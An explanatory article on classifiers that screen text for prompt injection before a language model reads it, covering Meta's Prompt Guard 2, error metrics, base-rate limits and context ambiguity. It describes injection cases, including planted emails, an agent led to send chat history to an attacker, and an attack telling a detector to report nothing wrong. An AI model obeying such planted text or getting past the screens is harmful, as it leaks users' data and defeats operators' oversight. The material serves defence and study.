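# Guardrail classifiers for prompt injection: why small models screen LLM inputs and how reliably they detect commands

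## Prompt injection and the classifier placed in front of the model

A guardrail classifier, or detector, is a machine-learning model that labels text as harmless or as an attack before a large language model, called the main model, processes it. One such attack is prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the company that runs the application or the person who uses it. The main model does the user's task and, in an agent, also calls tools such as a browser or a mail program. The classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the main model.

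In *SoK*, a survey of public attack data, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it. They note that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said so publicly since late 2025. A classifier is one way to contain it, and an operator can add one without retraining the main model. Its value depends on how many attacks it catches and how much ordinary text it blocks by mistake.

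### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers, and predicts what comes next. An application that summarizes email builds this sequence by joining the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the email, in that order. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, described how a developer could make a translation service with OpenAI's GPT-3 by appending the customer's text to one fixed sentence. The operator's instructions and the email are both tokens of the same kind, and training has made the main model inclined to act on sentences that read like requests.

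Willison compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a visitor types a fragment of database code into a form, a careless program pastes it into a command, and the database executes it. Parameterized queries reliably prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as code. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in an April 2023 update he called it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. Most providers now accept a system prompt separately from the other text, but the main model still receives everything as tokens in one context. In an August 2024 note in Willison (2022), *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, he acknowledged that system prompts have not proved fully reliable against instructions planted elsewhere.

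Damianakis and Psounis give the arrangement a compact notation. The input is a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data: retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, stored memories. The main model should follow s and u and treat d purely as material to work on. An attacker writes a text x and gets it into u or d, and looks for the x that gives the highest probability of a response R meeting the attacker's objective O:

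sup over x of Pr[ JUDGE(R, O) = true ]

JUDGE is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether the attack worked. The probability is needed because a language model can give different answers to the same input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^250 possible sequences of 50 tokens, so no blocklist can hold them all. However, Damianakis and Psounis argue that effective injections follow a fairly small number of recurring strategies. If they are right, a classifier could learn these strategies from examples and generalize to new injections.

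The same survey summarizes several vendors' documents as a ranking of authority, with the provider's and developer's instructions above the user's message and with tool results and retrieved text at the bottom. Lower text must not override higher text by default, however forcefully it is worded. Instruction-hierarchy training aims to make the main model follow such a ranking, obeying system, developer, user and tool text in that order when they conflict. The main model still receives the attacker's text under this approach, whereas a classifier works by blocking that text before it reaches the model.

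### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Suppose an operator has told an assistant to summarize, in two sentences, any email the user supplies. In a direct injection, the injected command is in the user's own message. The user tells the assistant to forget about summaries and write a limerick about cheese, and the assistant writes the limerick. In an indirect injection, the command is in other material the assistant reads. The user asks in good faith for a summary of a stranger's email, but the email contains a line asking any assistant that reads it to answer only with the word "pineapple", and the assistant does so.

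*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that plant instructions in text the victim's assistant is likely to retrieve, such as web pages, social media posts, emails and code repositories. The attacker needs no access to the assistant itself. The paper demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat and on its own test applications. It likened processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, because an assistant that can send mail or call other programs can act on a planted sentence. The line between direct and indirect injection commonly blurs when a user copies a passage from an attacker's page and pastes it into the chat, because the text is then in the user's message although the user did not write it.

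A jailbreak, by contrast, is a user's attempt to get content that the model's developer trained it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis separate the two by what the attacker's text overrides. A jailbreak overrides the model's own safety training, while an injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user, so there can be no injection without such instructions. A customer who gets a shop's support assistant to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection, though the recommendation is not generally forbidden content. Someone who gets a forbidden answer from a model with no system prompt has carried out only a jailbreak. Some attacks are both. Writers have not always kept the terms separate, and Greshake and colleagues themselves counted getting around content restrictions among the uses of prompt injection. The difference matters when choosing a classifier, because a filter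 trained to recognize dangerous subject matter would miss an injection that only tries to make the model output the word "pineapple".

Whether a text is an injection depends on facts outside the text, so a classifier that receives only the text lacks information it needs to tell, even if it was trained on injections. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but if the user asked for a summary, it is content to report and the assistant should not act on it. The sender can matter just as much, since a request for confidential figures may be routine from a colleague but an attack from an outsider.

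### From text to decision

In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) describe the usual arrangement as a gateway. The application passes each incoming text to the classifier before doing anything else with it. The classifier returns a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning a closer resemblance to the attacks in its training data. If the score is above a threshold fixed in advance, the application blocks the text, though some operators flag it for review instead. Otherwise, the application forwards the text unchanged to the main model. The classifier has no access to earlier requests or to the main model's output.

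The operator also has to decide which texts go through the gateway. Screening only the user's message would miss the email from the stranger, so protecting against indirect injection also requires scoring retrieved documents and tool results. Greshake and colleagues observed in 2023 that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved text, and they thought the filters were probably brittle anyway.

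Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. No value is the natural choice, and a score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean an even chance of an attack. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times from different random starting points and picked the threshold that worked best on a validation set each time. These thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An operator who reuses a threshold after updating a classifier may therefore get quite different behavior.

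If the classifier wrongly blocks a harmless text, the main model never receives it. Shire and Kim contrast this with a refusal by the main model, which a user can sometimes get past by rephrasing. If the classifier misses an attack, the main model may still ignore the planted instruction, so the share of attacks that get past the classifier is not the same measure as the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the main model does what the attacker wanted.

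### How to count the errors

Take an invented test of 1,000 texts, of which 100 are attacks, with the classifier's threshold already set.

| | Flagged | Passed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Four of the standard measures come straight from these counts:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags: 90/100, or 0.90.
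- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags: 45/900, or 0.05.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks: 90/135, or about 0.67.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.77. It is high only when both are high.

ROC-AUC describes a classifier over all thresholds, so it can't be computed from a table of results at just one. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under the curve is 1 for a classifier that ranks every attack above every harmless text and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, counting ties as half. But an operator uses only one threshold, and a classifier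 with an excellent area can still catch few attacks at the strict threshold that a busy service needs.

Precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of attacks in the test. On 500 attacks and 500 harmless texts, the same classifier's F1 rises from 0.77 to 0.92, with its recall and false-positive rate unchanged. Attacks are much rarer in real traffic. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or roughly one in 100,000. At that frequency, the classifier in the table would flag about 10,800 real injections and some 60 million harmless pages. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.001 would still leave more than a hundred false alarms for every injection caught. The scan's figure is a rough guide, because a deliberately targeted inbox will hold a larger share of attacks than the open web, and a scan counts only the injections its method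 can find. But it explains why researchers who think about deployment ask for recall at a very low false-positive rate and put less weight on F1.

### Naming the attack and building the first detectors

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter in which a sentence inside the text to be translated made GPT-3 abandon the translation. Others had found the weakness earlier. In *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the security company Preamble says it reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the consultancy NCC Group, gives the same order of events and credits the May report to Jon Cefalu.

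Perez and Ribeiro published the first systematic study of prompt injection, *Ignore Previous Prompt*, in November 2022. They built a framework for composing attacks on GPT-3 and found that simple handcrafted inputs were enough to misdirect it. They examined two outcomes, goal hijacking and prompt leaking. Goal hijacking changes the purpose of a prompt so that the model prints a phrase the attacker chose, and prompt leaking makes the model print some or all of the original prompt (*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, 2025).

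Screening classifiers, and the objections to them, are almost as old as the term "prompt injection". In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, dated 16 September 2022, Willison admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. A day later he discussed remedies that people were proposing to him, including classifying the user's text first and rejecting anything that looked like an injection. He expected false positives, and recalled web forums that had stripped out anything resembling an HTML tag, so nobody could use them to discuss HTML. Similarly, a translation service with an injection filter would be unable to translate an article about prompt injection. Researchers now use the term "over-defense" for a high false-positive rate on harmless text that resembles attacks.

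Willison's other objection was that a defense that works 99% of the time is no good in security, because attackers will search for the remaining 1% and share what they find. That is persuasive where one successful attack would be a disaster, but less so elsewhere. Willison himself allowed that a mitigation that is 95% effective might be good enough for some applications.

Public detectors followed in May 2023. On 14 May, Pienaar and Anver (2023) announced *Rebuff*, an open prototype that combined hand-written rules, a language model that examined incoming prompts, a store of past attacks for comparison, and canary tokens, which are markers placed in a prompt to reveal whether it has leaked. The documentation included a warning that Rebuff could not give complete protection. Three days later, the German company deepset began uploading *deberta-v3-base-injection* (2023), a small language model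 fine-tuned to label text as "INJECTION" or "LEGIT".

In its model card, deepset reports an accuracy of 0.9914 on its own evaluation set and states that the training data treat legitimate requests as questions or keyword searches. An ordinary user's instruction, such as a request to shorten a paragraph, is neither, and deepset advises anyone who finds the model "trigger-happy" to collect legitimate examples and retrain it. Protect AI reported scores above 0.999 for its *Fine-Tuned DeBERTa-v3 for Prompt Injection Detection* (2023), also on its own evaluation data. Shire and Kim object that the results in the model card for its successor come from a private test set that outsiders cannot verify.

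## How a screening classifier works and why it is small

Meta built its detector, Prompt Guard, from DeBERTa, the family of small language models that deepset and Protect AI had used. It released the first version in July 2024 and the second, Llama Prompt Guard 2, in April 2025. The second version comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of Prompt Guard 2 and the open-source toolkit for protecting agents that includes it.

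### Inside Llama Prompt Guard 2

Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) defines the first version's three labels. "Jailbreak" was for explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's training, "injection" was for commands that seemed out of place in a document, and "benign" was for everything else. An operator could block only jailbreaks in users' messages but both kinds of attack in web pages and tool results, where nobody expects to find prompts. Version 2 has two labels, "benign" and "malicious". According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for the larger size, a text is malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped the injection label because it was "too broad to be useful". An email that asks any assistant reading it to answer "pineapple" is an indirect injection, but it arguably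 falls outside version 2's definition of malicious.

The classifier cuts the text into tokens. Meta modified the tokenizer so that irregular spacing and broken-up words are less likely to keep the classifier from recognizing a phrase. An encoder then turns the tokens into vectors, or lists of numbers. Each layer of the encoder adjusts a token's vector using the tokens before and after it, whereas the main model, which predicts the next token, can use only the ones before. A final layer reduces the result to two numbers called logits, one for each label. Microsoft had already trained the encoders (mDeBERTa-base for the 86M model and DeBERTa-xsmall for the 22M model) on general text, so Meta only had to fine-tune them on labeled examples.

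The figure of 86 million parameters excludes the table that gives each token its starting vector. Meta counted another 192 million parameters in that table for the first version, which has the same base model. The table adds to the memory the classifier needs but hardly affects its speed, because looking up a vector takes almost no computation.

If b and m are the logits for "benign" and "malicious", the score is

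score = e^m / (e^b + e^m)

which always lies between 0 and 1. In an example in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a page for developers, a greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit override scores 1.000. Some software hides this number behind a verdict. The mozilla.ai documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* describes a wrapper that picks whichever label has the higher probability, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. An operator who wants a different balance of errors has to use the score itself.

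The classifier can read only 512 tokens at a time, or very roughly a page of English. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, which documents code for running the model on large batches, states that a text's score is the highest score of any of its segments. This keeps a long harmless passage from diluting the effect of one malicious sentence, but it also gives a long document more chances to trigger a false alarm. A 10,000-token web page has 20 segments. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments, and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of harmless pages of that length. The true figure is probably lower, because segments of the same page resemble each other, but a false-positive rate measured on short prompts can still greatly understate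 the rate for long documents.

Meta trained the classifier on a mixture of public datasets. The harmless examples include web text, user prompts and ordinary instructions to language models, and the malicious ones include injections and jailbreaks. Meta also added its own synthetic injections and attacks that its testers had produced against earlier versions.

### The training objective

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of a correct answer, so training can keep raising the model's confidence in harmless examples it already labels correctly. But the harmless texts in a training set are a tiny sample of all harmless text, and a model that fits them too closely may give a high injection score to unfamiliar harmless text.

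Meta's remedy is a penalty inspired by *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which proposed a way to recognize inputs unlike a model's training data. With two labels, the energy of a text x is

E(x) = −log(e^b + e^m)

and it becomes strongly negative when either logit is large. The 2020 method adds a term of the form max(0, c − E(x))² to the cross-entropy for unfamiliar inputs. The term is zero until the energy falls below a margin c, and then grows with the square of the gap. Meta describes its own version as a penalty on large negative energies for benign prompts.

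Suppose the margin is −4. A harmless text with b = 6 and m = −1 has an energy of about −6 and a penalty of about 4. Another with b = 2 and m = −2 has an energy of about −2 and no penalty. Their scores are roughly 0.001 and 0.018, so the classifier would confidently call both benign. The penalty therefore removes much of the incentive for extreme confidence without requiring the model to change its answer.

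Meta says that texts resembling known attacks now reliably receive the highest scores, even on unfamiliar data, and credits the new loss for a large gain in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. This is plausible because a few high-scoring harmless texts can push the threshold needed for that rate above the scores of most attacks. However, Meta also changed the training data, labels and tokenizer in the same release, so comparing the two versions can't show how much of the gain came from the loss.

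### Other ways to screen text

The simplest alternative is a list of patterns. LlamaFirewall lets developers add a scanner by writing a regular expression, a formula for matching text. Lasso Security offers a tool for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that checks every tool result against more than 50 patterns before the model processes it and inserts a warning if one matches. Rules like these run almost instantly, and a person can see why one matched. But they only cover wordings that somebody anticipated, whereas a trained classifier may also recognize a paraphrase.

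An operator can instead use a small general-purpose language model to check whether a text contains an injection. Anthropic's developer guide *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends screening users' messages and tool results with Claude Haiku 4.5, a lightweight model. For tool results, the application sends the raw output to Haiku and passes it to the main model only if Haiku detects no injection attempt. Anthropic advises constraining Haiku's answer to a fixed format so that code can act on it. This design needs no training, and the operator can change what it looks for by rewriting the prompt or adding examples. The prompt could also include the user's request, which would supply some of the context that a classifier of isolated texts lacks.

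A third option puts small classifiers, called heads, on top of a larger guard model. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* describes an open-source system of this kind, with four guard models ranging from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters. In its fast mode, the guard model processes the text once and produces a vector for the last token. Separate heads then use this vector to check for different kinds of threat in parallel. A team can add a category by training a new head without changing the guard model. The models also have a slower mode, intended for audits and human review, that writes an analysis before giving a verdict.

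The main model's own computations can also provide a signal. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, measure attention while the main model is processing its input, before it writes anything. Attention is the mechanism by which each token draws on others, and a model has many attention heads doing this in different ways. For each one, Qin and colleagues add up the attention that the last input token gives to the developer's instructions, S_ins, and to the data, S_data, and compute

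ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would yield 1,024 such ratios. Two linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take weighted sums of these ratios, then estimate whether the data contain an injection and whether the main model is about to follow it. BASIS refuses the input only if both answers are yes.

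That second estimate addresses a problem that ordinary false-positive rates don't measure. If an email contains an injection that the main model would have ignored, blocking the email denies the user a good summary. A text classifier has no information about the main model, so it can't distinguish these injections from ones the model would follow. But probes require access to the main model's internal computations, which customers of a commercial API normally don't have, and the developer has to train a separate probe for each model. Probes also act after the main model has started processing the attacker's text, so they are not strictly guardrail classifiers.

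### Testing the case for a small, separate model

Low cost is the clearest advantage. The hosting company Groq charges $0.04 per million tokens to run Prompt Guard 2 86M, according to modelcompare.dev's price listing for the model. At that price, screening a web page of 10,000 tokens costs $0.0004, and a million such pages cost $400. An operator can also run the classifier on its own hardware, with or without a GPU.

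LlamaFirewall also contains AlignmentCheck, which uses a general language model to check an agent's reasoning and latest action after each step and judge whether the action still serves the user's goal. The best-performing version used Llama 4 Maverick, which applies 17 billion parameters to each token. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so Maverick does about 200 times as much work per token as the 86M classifier. AlignmentCheck also reprocesses much of the agent's history at every step, while Prompt Guard processes each incoming text once.

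Delay matters for the same reason as cost, because the main model has to wait for the verdict. The published figures come from different setups and only support a rough comparison:

| Screening model | Reported delay | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 19.3 ms | 512 tokens on an Nvidia A100 GPU |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 92.4 ms | 512 tokens on an Nvidia A100 GPU |
| SingGuard-NSFA, fast mode | 45–57 ms | Hardware and text length not given |
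| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 860 and 1,490 ms | Two steps of one logged agent run |

An agent that makes 30 short tool calls would wait about 2.8 seconds for the 86M classifier, and about 35 seconds for AlignmentCheck at the average of its two logged times. This advantage shrinks on long documents. The 86M model would take 1.8 seconds to scan 20 segments one after another, so the operator needs enough hardware to scan them in parallel. SingGuard's figures suggest that a guard model with billions of parameters can also be fast if it processes the text once and doesn't write an answer. The case for an encoder with fewer than 100 million parameters therefore depends more on cost and on being able to run it almost anywhere than on speed.

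How small a screening model can be also depends on what it has to judge. AlignmentCheck judges whether an action serves a user's goal, which seems to require general reasoning. When Chennabasappa and colleagues ran it on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, it raised false alarms much more often than with the larger models. They gave Prompt Guard 2 the narrower task of detecting explicit override attempts, which they argue is easier because these attempts are repetitive and use similar words.

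An operator can add a classifier without retraining the main model, which is essential if the main model belongs to another company. For the best results, Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on text from the application it will protect, but this means training a much smaller model than the main one. Meta says the first version was small enough to fine-tune without a GPU.

The classifier takes plain text and returns a label, so unlike a probe, it can screen input for any main model, and an operator can switch main models without replacing it.

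Updates can also be quick. A developer can add a rule in minutes or train a new head without changing the guard model. The code DragonHPC documents for the first Prompt Guard repairs irregular spacing before the model scores the text, a workaround that needs no retraining. Retraining takes longer, and the new version may need a very different threshold, as Shire and Kim's experiment showed.

A classifier also has no tools. An agent that follows an injected command may send an email or delete a file, but a classifier can only return the wrong label. A general model used for screening can be limited in the same way if the application gives it no tools and accepts only a fixed set of answers. This limits the direct damage from an attack on the screen, but an injection wrongly labeled "benign" still reaches a main model that has tools.

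### Inspecting text before the agent acts on it

Screening can happen before the agent does anything wrong. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a travel-planning agent that loads a review page where an attacker has hidden instructions to send the user's chat history to another website. If Prompt Guard flags the page, LlamaFirewall drops it from the context and the main model never processes the instructions. If Prompt Guard misses them, AlignmentCheck can still stop the agent when its actions are no longer related to planning a trip.

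In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Anthropic favors inspecting tool results live, despite the added delay, because investigators may find no sign of an attack afterward. If a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data to an attacker, the log may show only a successful call that the agent had permission to make. Anthropic says results from networked tools need the same scrutiny as web pages, even when the tool itself is trustworthy. In Claude Code and in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, tool calls pass through proxies that can inspect the results before they enter the model's context. Anthropic says a small, fast model can do this inspection, and that "it doesn't need to be the one doing the reasoning."

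According to the same article, defenses based on models will never be 100% effective and should be combined with firm limits on what an agent can access.

An application can keep text that the screen flags and warn the main model about it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a component that scans file contents, web pages and other tool results before the agent receives them. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the component adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to the user's request. A false positive then does much less harm, because the agent can still use the text, but protection against real attacks depends on the main model following the warning.

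### Can an attacker fool the second model?

When Willison objected to screening with AI in 2022, he shared Marco Bueno's example of an attack that contained instructions for the main model to produce a certain output and for the injection detector to report that nothing was wrong. If the detector is also a language model that follows instructions, it has the same weakness as the model it protects.

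Zabihi (2025), co-founder of the security company Superagent, replied that Willison had been mostly right about the methods of the time. He wrote that attackers could fool general models such as GPT-3 with the same tricks that worked on the main model, while simple text classifiers handled nuance badly and raised too many false alarms. Zabihi has a commercial interest in arguing that AI defenses have improved, but his distinction between the two kinds of model is useful.

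Prompt Guard can't obey an instruction to report that a text is harmless, because it doesn't generate text and wasn't trained to follow instructions. Such an instruction may instead raise the score if it resembles attacks in the training data. A general model used as a screen is more vulnerable. A fixed answer format prevents it from writing anything unexpected, but an attacker's instructions may still lead it to choose the wrong answer. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge this risk for AlignmentCheck, which uses a large model. They reduce it by keeping raw tool results out of the model's input and scanning the rest with the small Prompt Guard encoder.

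Anyone can download Prompt Guard, and Meta warned in 2024 that attackers could use it to develop inputs that the classifier would mislabel. Meta still thought it was usually worth deploying, because less motivated attackers tend to reuse common techniques and a successful attack has to get past both the classifier and the main model. If 10% of attacks got past each, and the two failed independently, only 1% would get past both. Meta suggested that the combination might do even better, since elaborate prompts that defeat a language model's safety training tend to be easier for the classifier to spot. But independence is a poor assumption when an attacker can keep revising a text until it gets past both.

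The classifier would make some errors even if nobody tried to deceive it, because it isn't always possible to tell from the text alone whether it is an attack. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the first version, which was meant to detect injections more broadly, raised too many false alarms for this reason, and a larger encoder would have the same problem.

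## What theory says a text filter can and cannot decide

Even a well-trained classifier can make errors because attacks are rare, because it never receives some of the information it needs, or because it can do only limited computation.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 documents, 100 of which contain an injection, using a classifier with 97.5% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The classifier catches about 98 of the injections but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents. Its precision is therefore 97.5 / (97.5 + 9,999), or about 1%, so an employee reviewing the flagged documents would read roughly 100 harmless ones for every injection.

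If π is the share of documents that carry an injection, then

true alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × recall / false-positive rate

which here is 1/9,999 × 97.5, or about 1/103. Raising recall to 100% would barely change this, because recall was already close to its maximum. The false-positive rate has much further to fall. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to drop to about 0.01%, or one false alarm for every 10,000 harmless documents.

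*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The fallacy is interpreting a positive test without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, with two intrusions affecting ten records each. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He thought even that rate might be too high, since studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

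Shire and Kim did the same calculation for their fine-tuned DeBERTa detector. Its precision was 0.893 when one text in ten was an injection, 0.431 at one in a hundred and 0.070 at one in a thousand. At one in 10,000, the formula gives less than 0.01.

These calculations assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same as attacks become rarer. Rarity alone wouldn't change them, but real traffic usually contains different harmless text from the test set, which can raise or lower the false-positive rate. The calculations also treat each document separately, but an agent may read dozens of texts during one task, and each is another chance for a false alarm, like each segment of a long page. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that one of Protect AI's detectors wrongly flagged 30.1% of harmless tool results in simulated agent tasks, enough to interrupt 69.1% of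 the tasks.

A classifier with a precision of 1% may still be worth using. Of the roughly 990,000 documents that the company's classifier lets through, only two or three carry an injection. Screening cuts the rate of injections from 1 in 10,000 documents to about 1 in 396,000, a factor of 40, but also blocks 1% of harmless documents. This is worthwhile if an injection does more than about 103 times as much harm as blocking a harmless document. If the main model would have ignored nine injections out of ten anyway, a successful one has to do about 1,000 times as much harm. An assistant that can transfer money might meet that condition, but one that summarizes newsletters probably wouldn't.

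The operator can also have flagged documents checked again before acting on them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) suggests passing uncertain cases to a more expensive model or a person, drawing on research into classifiers that can defer such cases. Suppose the company sends all 10,097 flagged documents to a large model that has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% on them. About 93 injections and 100 harmless documents remain flagged, so precision rises to 48%. The large model reads only 1% of the traffic, so even if it costs 200 times as much per document as the classifier, the total bill only triples.

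The weak point in this reply is the large model's false-positive rate. A harmless document that looks enough like an attack to trigger the classifier may well trigger the large model too. If the large model wrongly flagged 10% of these documents, precision would be only about 8%.

### One sentence in two contexts

Chang and colleagues' example sentence, "Send the completed report to the address below", might come from a manager's memo whose instructions the user wants followed, or from an outsider who planted it in a document the user only wants summarized. A classifier that receives only the sentence gives it the same score both times, so it must be wrong in one case, however much data it was trained on.

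The size of the problem depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose the sentence appears 1,000 times, 900 times legitimately and 100 times as an attack. Passing it every time means missing 100 attacks, and flagging it every time means 900 false alarms. No threshold gives fewer than 100 errors. In general, if p(x) is the share of a text's appearances that are attacks, the lowest possible error rate for a classifier of text alone is the average of

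min(p(x), 1 − p(x))

over all the texts it receives.

This minimum could be small. It is zero if each text is always harmless or always an attack, and close to zero if attackers mostly use wordings that almost never occur in harmless text. This supports Meta's decision to limit Prompt Guard 2 to explicit override attempts, although a security article that quotes such an attempt remains ambiguous. A classifier also usually reads more than one sentence, and the rest of a page often gives clues about its purpose, but the classifier may use them badly. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a Protect AI detector scored an instruction 0.600 in meaningless padding but only 0.007 in a coherent document of the same length.

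If the classifier also receives the source and the user's task, it can give the sentence a low score in the manager's memo and a high one in the outsider's document. That removes this conflict, but others remain. The user might ask the assistant to carry out an outsider's instructions, which could be reasonable if the outsider is a client. An attacker might also have taken over the manager's account. Chang and colleagues stress that trusting a source doesn't mean authorizing every instruction it contains.

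They describe injections by nine properties. A reviewer can judge only three of them mainly from the attacker's text: whether the attack is split into parts, whether a person could understand it directly, and whether it depends on a condition. The reviewer also has to know what the user asked for to judge whether an instruction is on the user's topic, what it changes in the agent's actions or answers, or whether it would disrupt the task. Other properties, such as whether the agent keeps a memory that an attacker could alter, depend on the system.

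Attackers can also split an attack into parts that may each look harmless without the others. Chang and colleagues describe a published attack on the coding agent Devin in which two web pages each supplied part of the instructions. A classifier that scores each page separately never receives the combined instructions that make the attack dangerous.

Most detectors still judge the untrusted text alone, according to Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. Their own detector uses the user's request q and the whole document s to score each sentence s_j. It starts with an embedding φ, a function that turns text into a vector, and computes

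φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without s_j)

which measures how much the sentence changes the representation of the request and document together. The classifier receives this difference along with the sentence's own vector. The idea is that a line about breakfast fits a request to compare hotel reviews, while a line about forwarding messages doesn't.

The detector then removes only the sentences it scores above the threshold, so a false alarm removes one sentence, not the entire document. Liu and colleagues report that agents using it complete more tasks, face fewer successful attacks, or both, compared with earlier defenses. But the detector doesn't take the document's source as input, so if the user makes the same request about identical documents from a colleague and an outsider, both get the same scores.

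Supplying context doesn't guarantee that a classifier will use it well. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu gave Sheltron, a detector with 68 million parameters, the user's request as context. Sheltron's ROC-AUC on one set of agent tasks rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't cover this use, so this kind of input may have differed from its training data.

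Labeling a text as a tool result for Sheltron worked better. At the default threshold, the false-positive rate on clean tool results fell from 28.6% to 10.6% in one set of tasks and from 85.6% to 4.4% in another. But with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the label lowered recall in the first set and raised it only slightly in the second. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from shifting the scores, and an operator could get the same effect by changing the threshold.

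### A boundary the main model doesn't enforce

An application can normally identify the source of a text it fetches, because its own code opened the email or called the tool. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the main model has no equivalent secure way to distinguish sources. Like Willison, he contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

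He groups detection with marking the data and training the model to prioritize instructions, as methods that try to impose a distinction the technology lacks. He compares the main model to a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its access. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

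This is an argument against guarantees, and it doesn't imply that a classifier will miss many attacks. David C himself accepts measures that make injection harder, as long as nobody claims they stop it. He is more critical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword an attack, but that objection applies less to a trained classifier.

His main advice is to limit the damage with ordinary code. For example, he recommends giving a model that processes a text no more privileges than the person who supplied it. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to sensitive tools. Code can apply this rule without judging what the email means, so it avoids the ambiguity that a text classifier faces. However, the rule also blocks those tools when the stranger's request is legitimate.

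### Grammatical mood and function

Looking for commands does not let a filter avoid the context problem. A harmless document has little reason to give orders to an AI, but the grammatical form of a sentence is a poor guide to whether it is an order. The philosopher John Searle's *Indirect Speech Acts* (1975) discusses sentences that perform one act by way of another. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but at dinner it is a request. A student who answers an invitation to the movies with "I have to study for an exam" has declined it by making a statement about something else.

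Linguists call the form of a sentence its mood. The main ones are the imperative, the declarative and the interrogative, and each can be used to direct someone or for another purpose:

| Mood | Directs the listener | Does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative | "Send Ana the report." | "Have a good trip." |
| Declarative | "Ana needs the report by noon." | "Ana received the report at noon." |
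| Interrogative | "Could you send Ana the report?" | "Did Ana get the report?" |

A filter that flags imperatives would miss "Ana needs the report by noon", even if an agent treated it as a reason to send the report. It would also flag "Have a good trip". Recipes and software manuals are full of real instructions, but these are meant for a cook or a programmer. The imperative form doesn't show who is being addressed, so the filter also has to determine whether a command is meant for the model.

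Even that isn't enough for direct injection, because ordinary users also give the model orders, which the operator wants it to obey.

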